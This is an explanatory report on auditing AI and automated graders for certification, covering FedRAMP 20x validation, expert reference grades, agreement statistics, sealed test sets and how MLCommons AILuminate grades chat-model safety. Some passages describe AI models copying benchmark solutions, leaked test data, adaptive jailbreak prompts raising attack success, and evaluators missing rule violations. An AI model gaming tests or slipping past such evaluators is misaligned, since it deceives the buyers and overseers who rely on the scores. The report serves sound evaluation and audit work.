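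Some operators can't give an auditor full access because they rent the underlying model. Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, in *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, point out that traditional assurance methods assume an assessor can inspect the whole system, while suppliers of some models disclose nothing about how they trained them. Even when the training data is open, it is too large to examine in practice. An auditor can still measure how often a closed model makes grading mistakes, but it is harder to predict how the model will grade a kind of answer that nobody has tested.

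### How FedRAMP 20x works

FedRAMP 20x is an example of an audit in which the auditor has deep access. US agencies use FedRAMP certifications to judge whether a cloud service is secure enough for government data. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), the current rules have applied to new 20x certifications since 4 July 2026, and FedRAMP will stop accepting new certifications under the older Rev5 route on 11 June 2027.

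The requirements are outcomes. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 of them under 10 themes, such as encrypting information, reviewing logs and testing recovery from failures. The cloud provider decides how to show that it achieves each one, and usually writes software to check. These checks, called validations, can be simple database queries with no AI. Because the provider builds much of its own grader, an independent review of that grader is essential.

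According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the second pilot of 20x required automated validation for at least 70% of the indicators. The current rules (FedRAMP, 2026) instead recommend one automated method per indicator at Class B and require at least two at Class C and four at Class D, the strictest class.

Some indicators are hard to automate, such as one about security staff and budget. For that indicator, FedRAMP accepted a provider's own statement at the pilot's Low level. At the Moderate level, it expected automated evidence that security staff take part in everyday operations. Such evidence could show that security engineers approve software changes, but not whether the company employs enough of them.

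FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires providers to validate machine-based resources, such as servers, every seven days at Class B and every three days at Class C. They must validate everything else every three months. This schedule becomes compulsory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027.

Recognised assessors then check the provider's work. FedRAMP (2026) requires them to hold accreditation from A2LA, a US accreditation body, which reviews them every year and reassesses them fully every two years. They must also complete at least two assessments every two years. The provider still hires the assessor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system.

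At Class C, the assessor examines every indicator at least once a year. In the firewall example in FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), the assessor has to establish both that the provider has configured the firewall to block traffic and that traffic is actually blocked. Assessors must look at the measures themselves, including the code where appropriate, and report any disputes. FedRAMP decides whether to certify the service, and each agency decides whether the service suits its own use.

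### Tracing one green status

FedRAMP's guide for assessors lists seven questions for tracing an important validation from start to finish. Suppose a provider has to show that every account uses a sign-in method that resists phishing, such as a hardware key. Every three days a script searches the provider's directory for accounts without one, and if the script finds none, a dashboard turns green.

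The assessor first asks which resources and data are in scope. The directory may list employees but leave out contractors, who sign in through another system. The script would then run correctly on an incomplete list. To find the gap, the assessor needs a list from another source, such as payroll records and supplier contracts.

The auditor next traces the source of the data. A live query to the directory is better evidence than a spreadsheet that an employee exports and could edit. In the pilot, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* barred assessors from relying on screenshots and other static output, except to check the process that produced it.

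The third question is how the provider collects and transforms the data. Directories often return long lists one page at a time, so a script that reads only the first page, with 100 accounts, will miss the rest. In the medicines exam, software that turns handwriting into text could drop the decimal point from "0.5 mg", and the grader would then mark a dose the candidate never wrote.

The assessor also has to find the code, thresholds and human decisions that turn the data into a result. Someone may have set the dashboard to go green when 95% of accounts comply, or let managers exempt accounts by hand. In a company with 2,000 accounts, a 95% threshold could leave 100 exposed, any one of which could be enough for an attacker to get in.

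Asking what counts as a failure is the most likely way to expose a bad validation. If the directory is offline, the script may receive an empty list, find no unprotected accounts in it and turn the dashboard green. FedRAMP's *Phase 2 Pilot Assessment* asked assessors whether each automated validation would fail when it should, and whether anyone had tested this. This script is easy to test by creating an account with only a password and seeing whether the dashboard turns red. After the pilot, which drew 14 qualifying submissions, FedRAMP (2026) reported that reviews went faster when providers had defined failure clearly and assessors had read the validation code.

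The sixth question is how the provider detects and responds to a failed validation. The assessor can pick a past failure and find out who received the alert, how long the account stayed exposed, and whether someone fixed the account or just edited the script. FedRAMP requires providers to track and address a breakdown in the checking process as they would any other vulnerability.

Finally, the assessor compares the result with the final report. "All accounts protected" is misleading if the provider left 40 exempt accounts out of the count. At Class C, FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires daily figures for up to a year where they exist, which makes it harder for a provider to hide a month of poor results by reporting only a good final day.

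Running a faulty check more often doesn't fix it. A script that misses contractors will miss them on every run, which is about 120 times a year on a three-day schedule. A second automated method may miss them too if it reads the same incomplete directory, so the assessor should ask whether the two methods use different sources.

A red status can be a sign that the validation works. The guide tells assessors to distinguish a sound process that has found a real security problem from one that gives unreliable answers. If assessors treat every red status as a sign of faulty validation, they give providers a reason to loosen their checks.

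The same seven questions work for an AI grader, but auditors also need to ask whether it gives the same result from the same facts. FedRAMP's guide tells assessors to test validations for this. A script will normally pass, but a language model may not, as TryHackMe's 50 runs on one summary showed. Tracing can find a broken step in the medicines exam, but checking whether the false-pass rate is below 5% requires graded cases.

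### Should an assessor advise the provider?

Providers design their own validations, and advice from an assessor can help them fix a confusing one while there is still time. Assessors in the pilot valued the close collaboration. But an assessor who suggested a check has a reason to conclude that it works, and the provider is also paying for the assessment.

FedRAMP has moved back and forth on how independent assessors must be. The earlier *3PAO Obligations and Performance Standards* required them to be independent of any provider they assessed. *RFC-0017 Persistent Validation and Assessment Standard*, a later draft for 20x, would have allowed them to advise providers on how to validate and report, but not on the security of the system in general. Providers would have had to summarise any advice they acted on.

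In the pilot, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* (2025) went further by allowing advice on security itself and omitting the duty to disclose that advice. FedRAMP also waived a rule that barred assessors from assessing providers they had consulted for in the previous two years.

The 2026 rules bring back a two-year gap between advising on a cloud service and assessing it. They still allow advice during an assessment unless it is "likely" to compromise objectivity, whereas the pilot rules forbade advice that "might" do so. Neither rule specifies how much advice counts as an advisory service. The Class C assessment rules don't restore the disclosure duty.

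Dropping disclosure seems the worst of these changes, since a short list of the advice given would take little work to write and would let an agency judge for itself. For an AI grader, a sensible limit would let the auditor say that a failure rule is unclear or a log is incomplete, but not rewrite the prompt and then measure the result. If the auditor shows the operator which answers the grader got wrong, any retest needs new answers.

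### A scoping sheet for 10,000 decisions a year

Assessors in the FedRAMP pilot were unsure how deeply to test and how much to cover. A one-page sheet can settle both questions before an audit starts. For the medicines exam, it might read:

| Item | Agreed scope |
|---|---|
| Claim | The certificate-holder met version 3 of the home-care medicines standard in a written exam |
| Decisions covered | All 10,000 expected in 2027, including retakes and dictated answers |
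| Grader | Version 2.4, meaning the exact model, prompts, settings and scoring code |
| Pass mark | 70 out of 100, with staff review of scores from 67 to 73 |
| Ceilings, after staff review | False-pass rate 5%, false-fail rate 10%, wrong-certificate share 2% |
| Reported separately | The grader's error rates without staff review, errors for second-language candidates, and false passes on answers with a potentially fatal dose |
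| Access | Test queries, all 2027 logs, prompts and code, change records |
| Steps to trace | Identity check, answer, conversion to text, score, staff review, certificate register |
| Outside the audit | Whether people who write good answers give medicines safely in a patient's home |
| Possible findings | For each ceiling: met, exceeded, or too little evidence to tell |

The auditor and the buyer agree on the sample sizes separately, before the auditor draws any cases. "Too little evidence to tell" needs to be an allowed finding, because an auditor who must choose between "met" and "exceeded" will be under pressure to choose "met". The auditor should also state what the audit left out alongside the result, so that an agency doesn't mistake a good exam grader for proof of safe care.

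### Terms for the buyer's contract

The scoping sheet binds nobody until the operator signs it. The operator must be required to give auditors access, because an auditor with a duty to inspect can do little if the operator can refuse to cooperate. In FedRAMP's case, the draft standard would have required providers to open their validation code and settings to assessors, but the 2026 rules for Class C require only evidence that providers' measures exist and work, and merely recommend that providers give technical explanations.

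The agencies would need the operator to agree to at least these terms:

- It gives the auditor all the access on the scoping sheet within 10 working days. If it refuses, the auditor reports the claim as unproven and the buyer may end the contract.
- It keeps every answer, score, staff override and grader version for three years, so that another auditor can repeat the work.
- It gives 30 days' notice before changing the model, prompt or pass mark, and reports urgent fixes within two days.
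- It never issues a certificate when a score is missing or the grader has failed to run.
- It discloses any advice from the auditor that it acted on.
- If an error rate exceeds its ceiling, it stops issuing certificates automatically, tells buyers which certificates are in doubt, and pays for experts to grade those cases again.
- It answers for its suppliers' mistakes as well as its own.

The last term has a precedent in FedRAMP, which holds providers responsible for the accuracy of their certification package even when an outside adviser or tool supplied the information. Without this term, an operator could blame the company it rents the model from, and the agencies have no contract with that company.

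A supplier can retire a model that an operator rents, so the operator can't promise to keep it. The operator can still agree to pass on the supplier's notice, and to run an agreed set of answers through the old model and its replacement while both are available.

A small agency that hires 30 workers a year is unlikely to get all of this. It could join with other agencies, or settle for the error ceilings, the access to logs and a right to leave if the operator breaks either promise.

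## Setting the reference grades that the AI grader is compared with

An auditor must know which candidates should fail the medicines exam to check that the AI grader passes no more than 5% of them. For written answers, the auditor can learn this only from experts' reference grades. A mistake in a reference grade can make a correct AI grade look wrong or hide a real error.

One expert's opinion is the cheapest reference, but a weak one. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of the grades was .58 for a single professor and .96 for the average of all 17, where 1 would mean that grades differed only because the essays did.

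The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much each extra grader helps. If one grader's reliability is r, the average of k graders has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). If r is .58, reliability rises to .73 with two graders, .81 with three and .87 with five, so the second grader helps most. The formula assumes that graders make different mistakes, but five nurses who all learned the same outdated rule will agree and still be wrong.

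A noisy reference also makes a good grader look bad. Even a perfect grader's marks would have a correlation of only about .76 (the square root of .58) with one professor's marks. If an auditor found a correlation of .7, most of the gap between that and a perfect correlation would come from noise in the professor's marks, not from the grader's errors.

### From rubric to reference grade

The experts start by writing a rubric from version 3 of the medicines standard. They shouldn't copy the rubric in the grader's prompt, because any mistake in it could then affect both sets of grades, which would agree even though both were wrong. The experts' rubric lists what earns credit, which alternative answers are acceptable, and which errors mean the candidate fails the whole paper. For a question about a missed dose of a blood thinner, ringing a pharmacist or ringing the out-of-hours doctor might each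 earn the point, while doubling the next dose might mean failing the paper.

Detailed rubrics are worth the effort. In a German mock exam that Nagl reviews, the spread between graders was 5.25 points in a group without a point scheme and 2.94 in a group with one. But detailed rubrics take a long time to write. In one Chinese legal benchmark, experts spent about three hours writing each question and its rubric. If graders find a fault in the rubric halfway through, they have to correct it, number the new version and regrade every answer that the change affects.

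The experts then practise on the same 20 or so answers, compare their grades and discuss the differences. The audit does not use those answers. Exam boards in England do something similar, called standardisation, which Williamson (2026) describes in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the exams regulator Ofqual. A rubric without this training may not be enough, since Nagl cites research in which shared criteria alone did not make law marking consistent.

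Two experts then grade every answer without seeing each other's grades, the AI's grade or the candidate's name. According to research that Nagl cites, graders tend to move towards a grade they have already seen, so an auditor who shows the experts the AI's grade to save time will get a higher agreement figure that means very little.

The auditor measures how often the two experts agree before they discuss their grades, because discussion will settle most of their differences. If agreement is low, the auditor needs to find out why. If the experts read a criterion differently, they can reword it and grade again. If they disagree about what safe practice is, rewording won't help, and the standard itself may be too vague to support a certificate.

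When the first two graders disagree, a third, more senior expert grades the answer without seeing their grades, then reads both graders' reasons and decides the final grade. This expert should also check a random sample of the answers on which the first two agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

The experts will still disagree about some answers, and the auditor should record these as contested. Suppose the experts grade 500 answers and agree on 390 passes and 90 fails but not on the other 20. The AI grader passes 4 of the 90 fails, a false-pass rate of 4.4%, which is under the ceiling. It also passes 15 of the contested answers. If all 20 contested answers count as fails, its false-pass rate is 19 out of 110, or 17%.

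So the operator's claim can be true or false depending on how the contested 4% of answers are counted. The auditor and the buyer should agree beforehand how to count them, and the auditor should publish the result both ways. Forcing a single grade onto contested answers can also lead an operator to choose the wrong grader. Nagl cites a study in which AI judges performed up to 31% worse when they were selected by comparing their grades with forced single labels.

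### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of cases that get the same grade from both sides. Suppose Grader C sorts 100 answers into fail, pass and merit:

| | C gives fail | C gives pass | C gives merit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference grade: fail | 8 | 12 | 0 | 20 |
| Reference grade: pass | 0 | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Reference grade: merit | 0 | 2 | 38 | 40 |
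| Total | 8 | 52 | 40 | 100 |

C matches the reference on 8 + 38 + 38 answers, so exact agreement is 84%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. If C handed out its 8 fails, 52 passes and 40 merits at random, it would still match the reference on about 38.4 answers. It matched 84, which is 45.6 above chance out of a possible 61.6, so its kappa is 45.6 divided by 61.6, or 0.74. This correction helps identify a grader that passes everyone. Graders A and B, from the earlier example, both agreed with the experts 90% of the time, but A's kappa is 0 and B's is 0.56.

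Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, also accounts for how far apart the grades are. A disagreement of one band counts as 1 and a disagreement of two bands counts as 4, the square of the distance. C's 16 mistakes are all off by one band, so they total 16, while random grading would average 95.2. C's QWK is 1 minus 16/95.2, or 0.83.

Many people would be happy with a QWK of 0.83, but C has passed 12 of the 20 candidates who should fail. Compare it with Grader D, which also makes 16 mistakes, split evenly between giving a merit for a pass and a pass for a merit:

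| | Grader C | Grader D |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| QWK | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| False-pass rate | 60% | 0% |

None of the three agreement measures gives special weight to the line between fail and pass, although only that line decides who gets a certificate. Correlation can hide even more disagreement, because it ignores how harshly a grader marks. An auditor should therefore publish the full table of grades, along with the false-pass and false-fail rates at the pass mark.

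Operators often compare how well their grader agrees with humans to how well two humans agree with each other, which can be unfair to the humans. In a legal research benchmark that Nagl reviews, AI judges reached a kappa of .71 to .73 with the majority view of three attorneys, while the attorneys reached .64 with each other. A majority view is less noisy than one attorney's view, so it was easier for the AI to agree with. A fairer test leaves out each attorney in turn, then compares both that attorney and the AI with the remaining attorneys.

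### University essays and the pull towards the middle

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the 2026 report of a Cambridge-led project, shows how much agreement can vary. At three UK universities, 125 students volunteered 761 psychology essays that already had official marks. The researchers had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark each essay out of 100. They tested 27 prompts per model, some with a full rubric and a warning against middling marks, then combined the marks from each model's best prompt.

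| University | Essays | Same degree band as human | Average difference in marks | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

There are five bands, from First to fail. The AI and the human chose the same band about 44% of the time on average, weighted by the number of essays. The report's summary gives the range as 35% to 65%. The researchers concluded that none of the systems was good enough yet, even though agreement at Cambridge was close to what they would expect between two human markers.

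Student Voice AI's *Cambridge AI marking study finds gaps in agreement with human grades* (2026) reports that the Cambridge essays came from invigilated exams, the Manchester ones were coursework and Nottingham's were a mixture, so these figures don't show that AI marks Cambridge students better. They do show that an operator can't assume an accuracy figure from one exam applies to another. The figures may also slightly overstate the AI's accuracy, because the researchers chose the prompts using 153 of the essays they later included in the results.

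All three models gave marks closer to the middle than the human markers did. On average, they gave several points less to an essay that a human had marked 75, and several points more to one that a human had marked 50. The spread of the AI marks was 47% to 82% of the spread of the human marks, depending on the model and the university.

Noise in the human marks may explain part of this. An essay with a mark of 75 is more likely to have had a generous marker than a harsh one, so even an accurate grader would tend to mark it a little lower. If the official marks had a reliability of about .6, like the law professors' grades, a perfect grader's marks would have only about 77% of their spread. On that assumption, the mildest result, 82%, would not be a fault, but 47% would still be a serious one. Several independent marks per essay would help separate noise in the human marks from faults in the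 AI grader, but OpRaise had only the official mark, which the researchers acknowledge is an imperfect measure of quality.

In certification, this bias causes false passes if the pass mark is below the middle of the range, because weak answers gain points, and false fails if it is above the middle, because good answers lose points. Other graders may have a different bias. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) describes a separate paper claiming that AI tools typically give higher marks on average.

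The models also agreed with one another much better than they agreed with people, with a QWK above 0.74 between any two models. All three shared the same bias, so an operator who used them as a cheap substitute for a panel of experts could not have detected the bias by checking whether they agreed.

### Doing better than a non-expert

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result against a weaker comparison in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They found that giving a model the task and the full rubric in one prompt beat most of the more elaborate methods they tried, such as splitting a rubric into weighted sub-criteria. They then compared the best version, which used GPT-4.1, with people who had no special expertise, taking the combined grades of experts as correct.

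Three administrative assistants graded school essays with an average error of about 16% of the scale. The AI grader's error was 3 percentage points lower, a statistically significant difference. Three research assistants with little biology training graded specialist biology answers with an error of about 14%. The AI's error was 1.5 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI also cost less than a thousandth as much.

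The models are now old, and Dev and colleagues say this was a small pilot, with only three people per task. They recommend using AI graders to replace or support non-experts in evaluating language models, which seems reasonable. But an exam that decides who may give medicines would normally have expert examiners, and outperforming an administrative assistant is no evidence that an AI grader can replace those experts.

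The two studies also show that an average error is hard to interpret without knowing how markers use the scale. At Cambridge, OpRaise's AI marks were off by 5.2 out of 100 on average, compared with 13% in the RAND study. But British markers rarely use the top or bottom of the scale, and most degree bands are only ten marks wide, so a five-mark error is half a band.

### When the answer key is wrong

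Expert disagreement seems avoidable in software, because a program can test whether an answer works. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 real programming problems, and an AI model solves one if its fix passes automatic tests. These tests serve as a carefully checked answer key, since three experts independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

SWE-bench Verified was still badly flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in at least 82 of them (59.4%). At least 16% of the full set of 500 problems is therefore seriously faulty.

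In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test checked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in this result, since strict tests lower its models' scores. It also chose problems that a model had failed, which made it more likely to find tests that reject correct work than tests that accept bad work. An answer key that accepts bad work is usually the greater danger for a certificate.

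OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and later retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Software flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, while a review by five engineers per task found 249 broken. The engineers formed their own view before reading the AI's analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review.

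This time, some faults let bad work through. The engineers identified tests that pass incomplete fixes as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. The engineers looked only at the flagged tasks, so the other 445 may also contain faults.

The best model had passed 80.3% of these tasks. If 30% were broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests could explain some of those passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, so cheating could explain others. Either way, a high score did not show that the answer key was sound.

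An auditor of an exam grader should expect some faulty reference grades too. To find them, the auditor should recheck the cases where the grader and the experts disagree, along with a random sample of cases where they agree, without telling the reviewers which are which. If the auditor rechecks only the disagreements, which already count as errors by the grader, corrections can lower the measured error rate but not raise it.

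### Agreement or justification

People who build graders often treat a grade as a prediction of the grade a human would give, and judge the grader by how often the two match. Christodoulou and Wheadon defend agreement as evidence in *The black box of AI assessment*. Their company sells a system in which AI and human judges choose the better of two pieces of writing. They report that two people agree about 85% of the time and that AI agrees with people 82–83% of the time, and infer that people and AI value the same things. Most of the large disagreements they reviewed came from people pressing the wrong button or struggling with bad handwriting.

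Nagl argues that agreement with examiners isn't enough for legal exams, and that a grader must apply a stated standard and justify the result. German examiners may not mark a well-argued, defensible solution wrong because it differs from the model answer, or penalise the same error twice. They must also give the candidate the essential reasons for the grade. A grader could agree with examiners 95% of the time and still break all of these rules in the other 5% of cases.

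Three examiners disagreed about the same Thai bar exam answer where the grading rules gave no guidance. Of 26 AI judges, 22 gave a score in or near the range of the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's reading, which was also defensible. An auditor who measured agreement with the majority would count this as a success.

A grader can also agree with experts for the wrong reasons. In the OpRaise study, the AI marks rose slightly with essay length, vocabulary range and sentence complexity, while the human marks hardly did. Such a grader, like the older scoring engines, will look fairly accurate only until weak candidates learn which features raise its marks.

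Williamson narrows the dispute by asking what the AI grader is for. If an operator only wants to reproduce human marking, flaws included, agreement with human markers is most of the evidence it needs. If the operator claims that the grader improves on human marking, agreement can't prove the claim, because a better grader would have to disagree with the humans when they are wrong.

Asking for reasons has its own problems. Christodoulou has considered whether human markers are as much a "black box" as the AI, and Williamson notes that the steps an AI system reports may not reflect how it reached its answer. A written standard does not guarantee correct grading either. In a Polish study that Nagl reviews, an AI grader had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to three AI-written judgments that the exam committee had failed for fundamental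 errors. The committee had given them between 8 and 37 points.

A grader's reasons are still valuable if someone tests them. An auditor can delete the sentence that the grader cites for a point and see whether the grader still awards the point. For a certificate, agreement with a careful panel at the pass mark seems the minimum, because people who rely on it need the decision to be right. Reasons also give a failed candidate something to contest and help the auditor find errors that checking agreement alone would miss.

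The experts should record their reasons next to each reference grade. Suppose they fail a candidate for doubling a dose, and the AI grader fails the same candidate for poor spelling. The agreement table will show a match, but the grader may well pass the next candidate who doubles a dose and spells well.

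## Testing the grader on sealed cases

Reference grades test a grader fairly only on cases that its operator hasn't used to improve it. Operators usually try a prompt on a batch of graded answers and adjust it until the grader makes few mistakes. The validation figure they publish then measures how well the grader does on the same answers they used to adjust it.

An operator can fool itself in this way without reading any of the grader's mistakes. Suppose it tries 20 prompts on the same 100 unfit answers, and each prompt would pass 8% of unfit candidates in the long run. If the prompts' mistakes are unrelated, the best one will typically pass only about three of the 100 by luck. The operator then picks that prompt and reports a false-pass rate of 3%, but the prompt will still pass about 8% of new unfit answers. Real prompts share many mistakes, so the gap is usually smaller. Applicants can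 do the same thing. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a leading AI lab privately tested 27 versions of a model on a public ranking and then published the best.

A sealed test set consists of cases with reference grades that neither the operator nor the applicants have seen, so the operator can't fit the grader to them, choose the best of 20 results or leave out awkward kinds of answer. If the false-pass rate is 3% in the operator's validation and 9% on the sealed set, the auditor should first ask the experts whether the sealed cases are unusually hard. If they aren't, nobody should rely on the 3% figure.

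What needs to stay secret depends on the applicant. In the medicines exam, the auditor seals a set of fresh answers. A scheme that certifies AI models also has to hide its questions from the models' developers, who could otherwise train on them. Hidden questions make the test of the model fairer, but they are no evidence that the grader scores the replies correctly. To check the grader, an auditor still needs sealed replies with reference grades.

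### Building the test set

The grader for the medicines exam has instructions for each question, so the auditor can't test it with new questions. The sealed cases have to be new answers to the exam's own questions. Past candidates' answers won't do, because they are in the operator's logs and may have helped to shape the prompt. The auditor therefore recruits people to sit the exam, and the set might look like this:

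| Part of the set | Answers | Who writes them |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly fit | 200 | Experienced care workers |
| Just above the pass mark | 150 | Recent trainees |
| Just below the pass mark | 150 | Recent trainees |
| Clearly unfit | 150 | Untrained people, plus nurses who put one dangerous error into a good answer |
| Fit, second language | 200 | Experienced workers who learned English as adults |
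| Fit, dictated | 200 | Experienced workers who speak their answers |

The experts' grades determine which part each answer ends up in. If two experts spend ten minutes each on every answer, grading all 1,050 answers takes 350 hours of expert time.

A random draw would be simpler, but it would contain few of the cases where mistakes are most likely. If 4% of candidates are just below the pass mark, a random 1,050 would include only about 42 of them. Planted errors can help expose a grader that is swayed by good writing, because it would pass a fluent answer containing one fatal dose. The experts will hardly disagree about the reference grade for such an answer. Planted errors can look artificial, though, so they shouldn't make up all of the unfit cases.

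The number of unfit answers needed depends on the ceiling set for the false-pass rate. A grader with a true rate of 5% would have no false passes on 59 unfit answers less than one time in 20, so a clean run of 59 is reasonable evidence that the rate is below 5%. But a grader with a true rate of 3% would have a clean run only about one time in six, so a test this small would usually fail to show that its rate is below 5%. With 300 unfit answers, the auditor can allow up to eight false passes and still draw the same conclusion. A grader with a true rate of 2% would stay within that limit about 85% of the time, although one at 3% would do so less than half the time.

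Those figures assume a random draw from everyone who should fail. In the set above, half of the unfit answers are just below the pass mark, compared with perhaps a fifth of real unfit candidates. Suppose the grader passes 24 of the 150 answers just below the mark (16%) and 3 of the 150 clearly unfit ones (2%). Weighting the two rates by the real mix of candidates gives 0.2 × 16% + 0.8 × 2%, or 4.8%, just under the operator's 5% ceiling. With samples of this size, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6.6%, so the correct finding is "too little evidence to tell". Without the weighting, the rate would be 27 out of 300, or 9%, and the operator would appear to have broken its ceiling.

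The auditor needs enough cases from each group of candidates. To have a good chance of noticing that a grader fails 20% of competent second-language candidates but only 10% of competent fluent ones, the auditor needs about 200 of each. The auditor should compare answers that the experts scored about the same, because otherwise a real difference between the candidates could look like a fault in the grader. The auditor can test for bias more precisely by having an editor rewrite the same answer in fluent and in halting English, without changing the medical content, and checking whether both versions pass.

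### Custody, leaks and replacement

One named custodian, who works for neither the operator nor its model supplier, should keep the sealed set encrypted and record everyone who opens it. Before the test, the auditor publishes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The buyer can then confirm that the auditor didn't swap any cases after seeing the results.

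The people who write the cases can leak them too. MLCommons, whose AILuminate benchmark depends on hidden prompts, forbids its prompt suppliers from licensing the same material to anyone else. A checklist in *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) records that MLCommons had not searched the web for copies of the prompts or planted marker text that could later reveal whether a model had trained on them. Both precautions seem easy for an auditor to take with its own set.

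The hardest leak to prevent comes from running the test. The operator's system has to read an answer to grade it, and if the operator rents its model, the supplier's system usually reads the answer too. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test material in about half of 31 models. They argue that even an honest promise not to keep logs can be broken by accident.

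The strictest policy is to retire every case once the operator's system has read it, but each audit then takes another 350 hours of expert time. Replacing only a third of the set each time takes less work, and the cases that are kept help to detect leaks. If the grader passes 4% of the unfit answers it has graded before and 12% of equally difficult new ones, the old answers have probably leaked.

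Feedback can also reveal sealed cases. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, a developer gets a grade report after the official test but no list of the prompts its model failed. This keeps the prompts secret, but it also makes a mistaken verdict hard to challenge. An operator under audit should get more detail, because the reference grade may be wrong. The auditor can show the operator the disputed cases, let it object, and have a new expert decide. The auditor can then retire those cases.

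### How AILuminate grades AI models

AILuminate tests whether chat models give dangerous replies in 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. Version 1.0 has 12,000 hidden prompts and 12,000 practice prompts, with 1,000 of each per category. Some are written as if by a naive user with bad intentions, and others as if by a user who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

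Three suppliers wrote the prompts, and MLCommons drew the practice and hidden sets at random from the same pool, so a model should score about the same on each. If a developer trains its model on the practice prompts, the model should do better on those than on the hidden ones, and MLCommons can investigate the gap. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts to rotate into the hidden set. A model could still learn the suppliers' habits and improve on both sets without becoming much safer.

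The prompts also don't imitate an expert attacker who adapts to each reply. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study in which a tool repeatedly refined its prompts and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A good grade is therefore weak evidence that a model would withstand a determined attacker.

A group of language models, called an ensemble, classifies each reply as violating or not. Some are safety models that MLCommons trained further, and others are general models with special prompts. MLCommons keeps secret which models it uses and how it combines their verdicts, because a developer could otherwise install the same ensemble as a filter and get a perfect score for a system that isn't perfectly safe.

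Staff at two companies supplied the human labels. Three people rated each reply, and the majority decided the label. Ghosh and colleagues write that human ratings serve to "assess and improve" the ensemble, but they don't describe a separate set kept only for assessment. If the same ratings were used for both, the measured error would understate the true error, as it would for any operator that validates a grader on the answers used to tune it.

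Ghosh and colleagues call evaluator error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. They designed the ensemble to miss as few violations as possible and accept that it therefore flags many safe replies. But their account of the ensemble and the grading doesn't report how often it makes either error. MLCommons could keep the models secret and still let an independent auditor run sealed replies through the ensemble and publish both error rates.

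Another safety benchmark is a better example of what to disclose. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares an automated evaluator with human labels on whether a model gave in to an attempt to make it break its rules. The two disagreed on 84 replies. By the human labels, the evaluator had missed a violation in 74 of these and raised a false alarm in 10. Reviewers then relabelled all 84 without seeing either verdict, and confirmed 58 of the misses and 8 of the false alarms. They rechecked only disagreements, but the evaluator's confirmed mistakes were mostly false passes.

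AILuminate turns the share of violating replies into a grade. Only the top grade has a fixed threshold. The others depend on a reference score, which MLCommons sets to the worse of the scores from the two best-scoring small open models.

| Grade | Share of replies that the ensemble classes as violating |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% (12 replies in 12,000) |
| Very Good | At most half the reference |
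| Good | More than half, but less than 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | At least 1.5 times, but less than 3 times the reference |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference |

This method guarantees that at least two small open models always earn Good or better, however safe models are in general. MLCommons' version 1.0 results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, lists the small open model Gemma 2 9B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same grade, Very Good.

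Evaluator error can also change the grades. Suppose the ensemble wrongly flags 1% of safe replies and misses 20% of violating ones. (Both rates are invented.)

| | True violations | Deserved grade | Measured violations | Grade received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1% | | 1.79% | |
| Model P | 0.05% | Excellent | 1.04% | Good |
| Model Q | 0.3% | Very Good | 1.24% | Good |
| Model R | 4% | Poor | 4.16% | Fair |

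Ghosh and colleagues point out that the reference score has the same bias, and argue that this substantially reduces the effect on grades. In this example, it keeps safe models from looking terrible, but the grades still bunch in the middle, which benefits the most dangerous model. A model could earn Excellent only if the ensemble wrongly flagged fewer than about one in 1,000 safe replies. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that a result's margin of error can span more than one grade.

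Buyers could easily take Good to mean safe. MLCommons itself warns that its tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that a bad result reveals a problem but a good one doesn't show that a model is safe. It also writes that it sees little long-term incentive to cheat, but the lab that tested 27 versions of its model evidently wanted to look good on a ranking.

### The double-blind pilot

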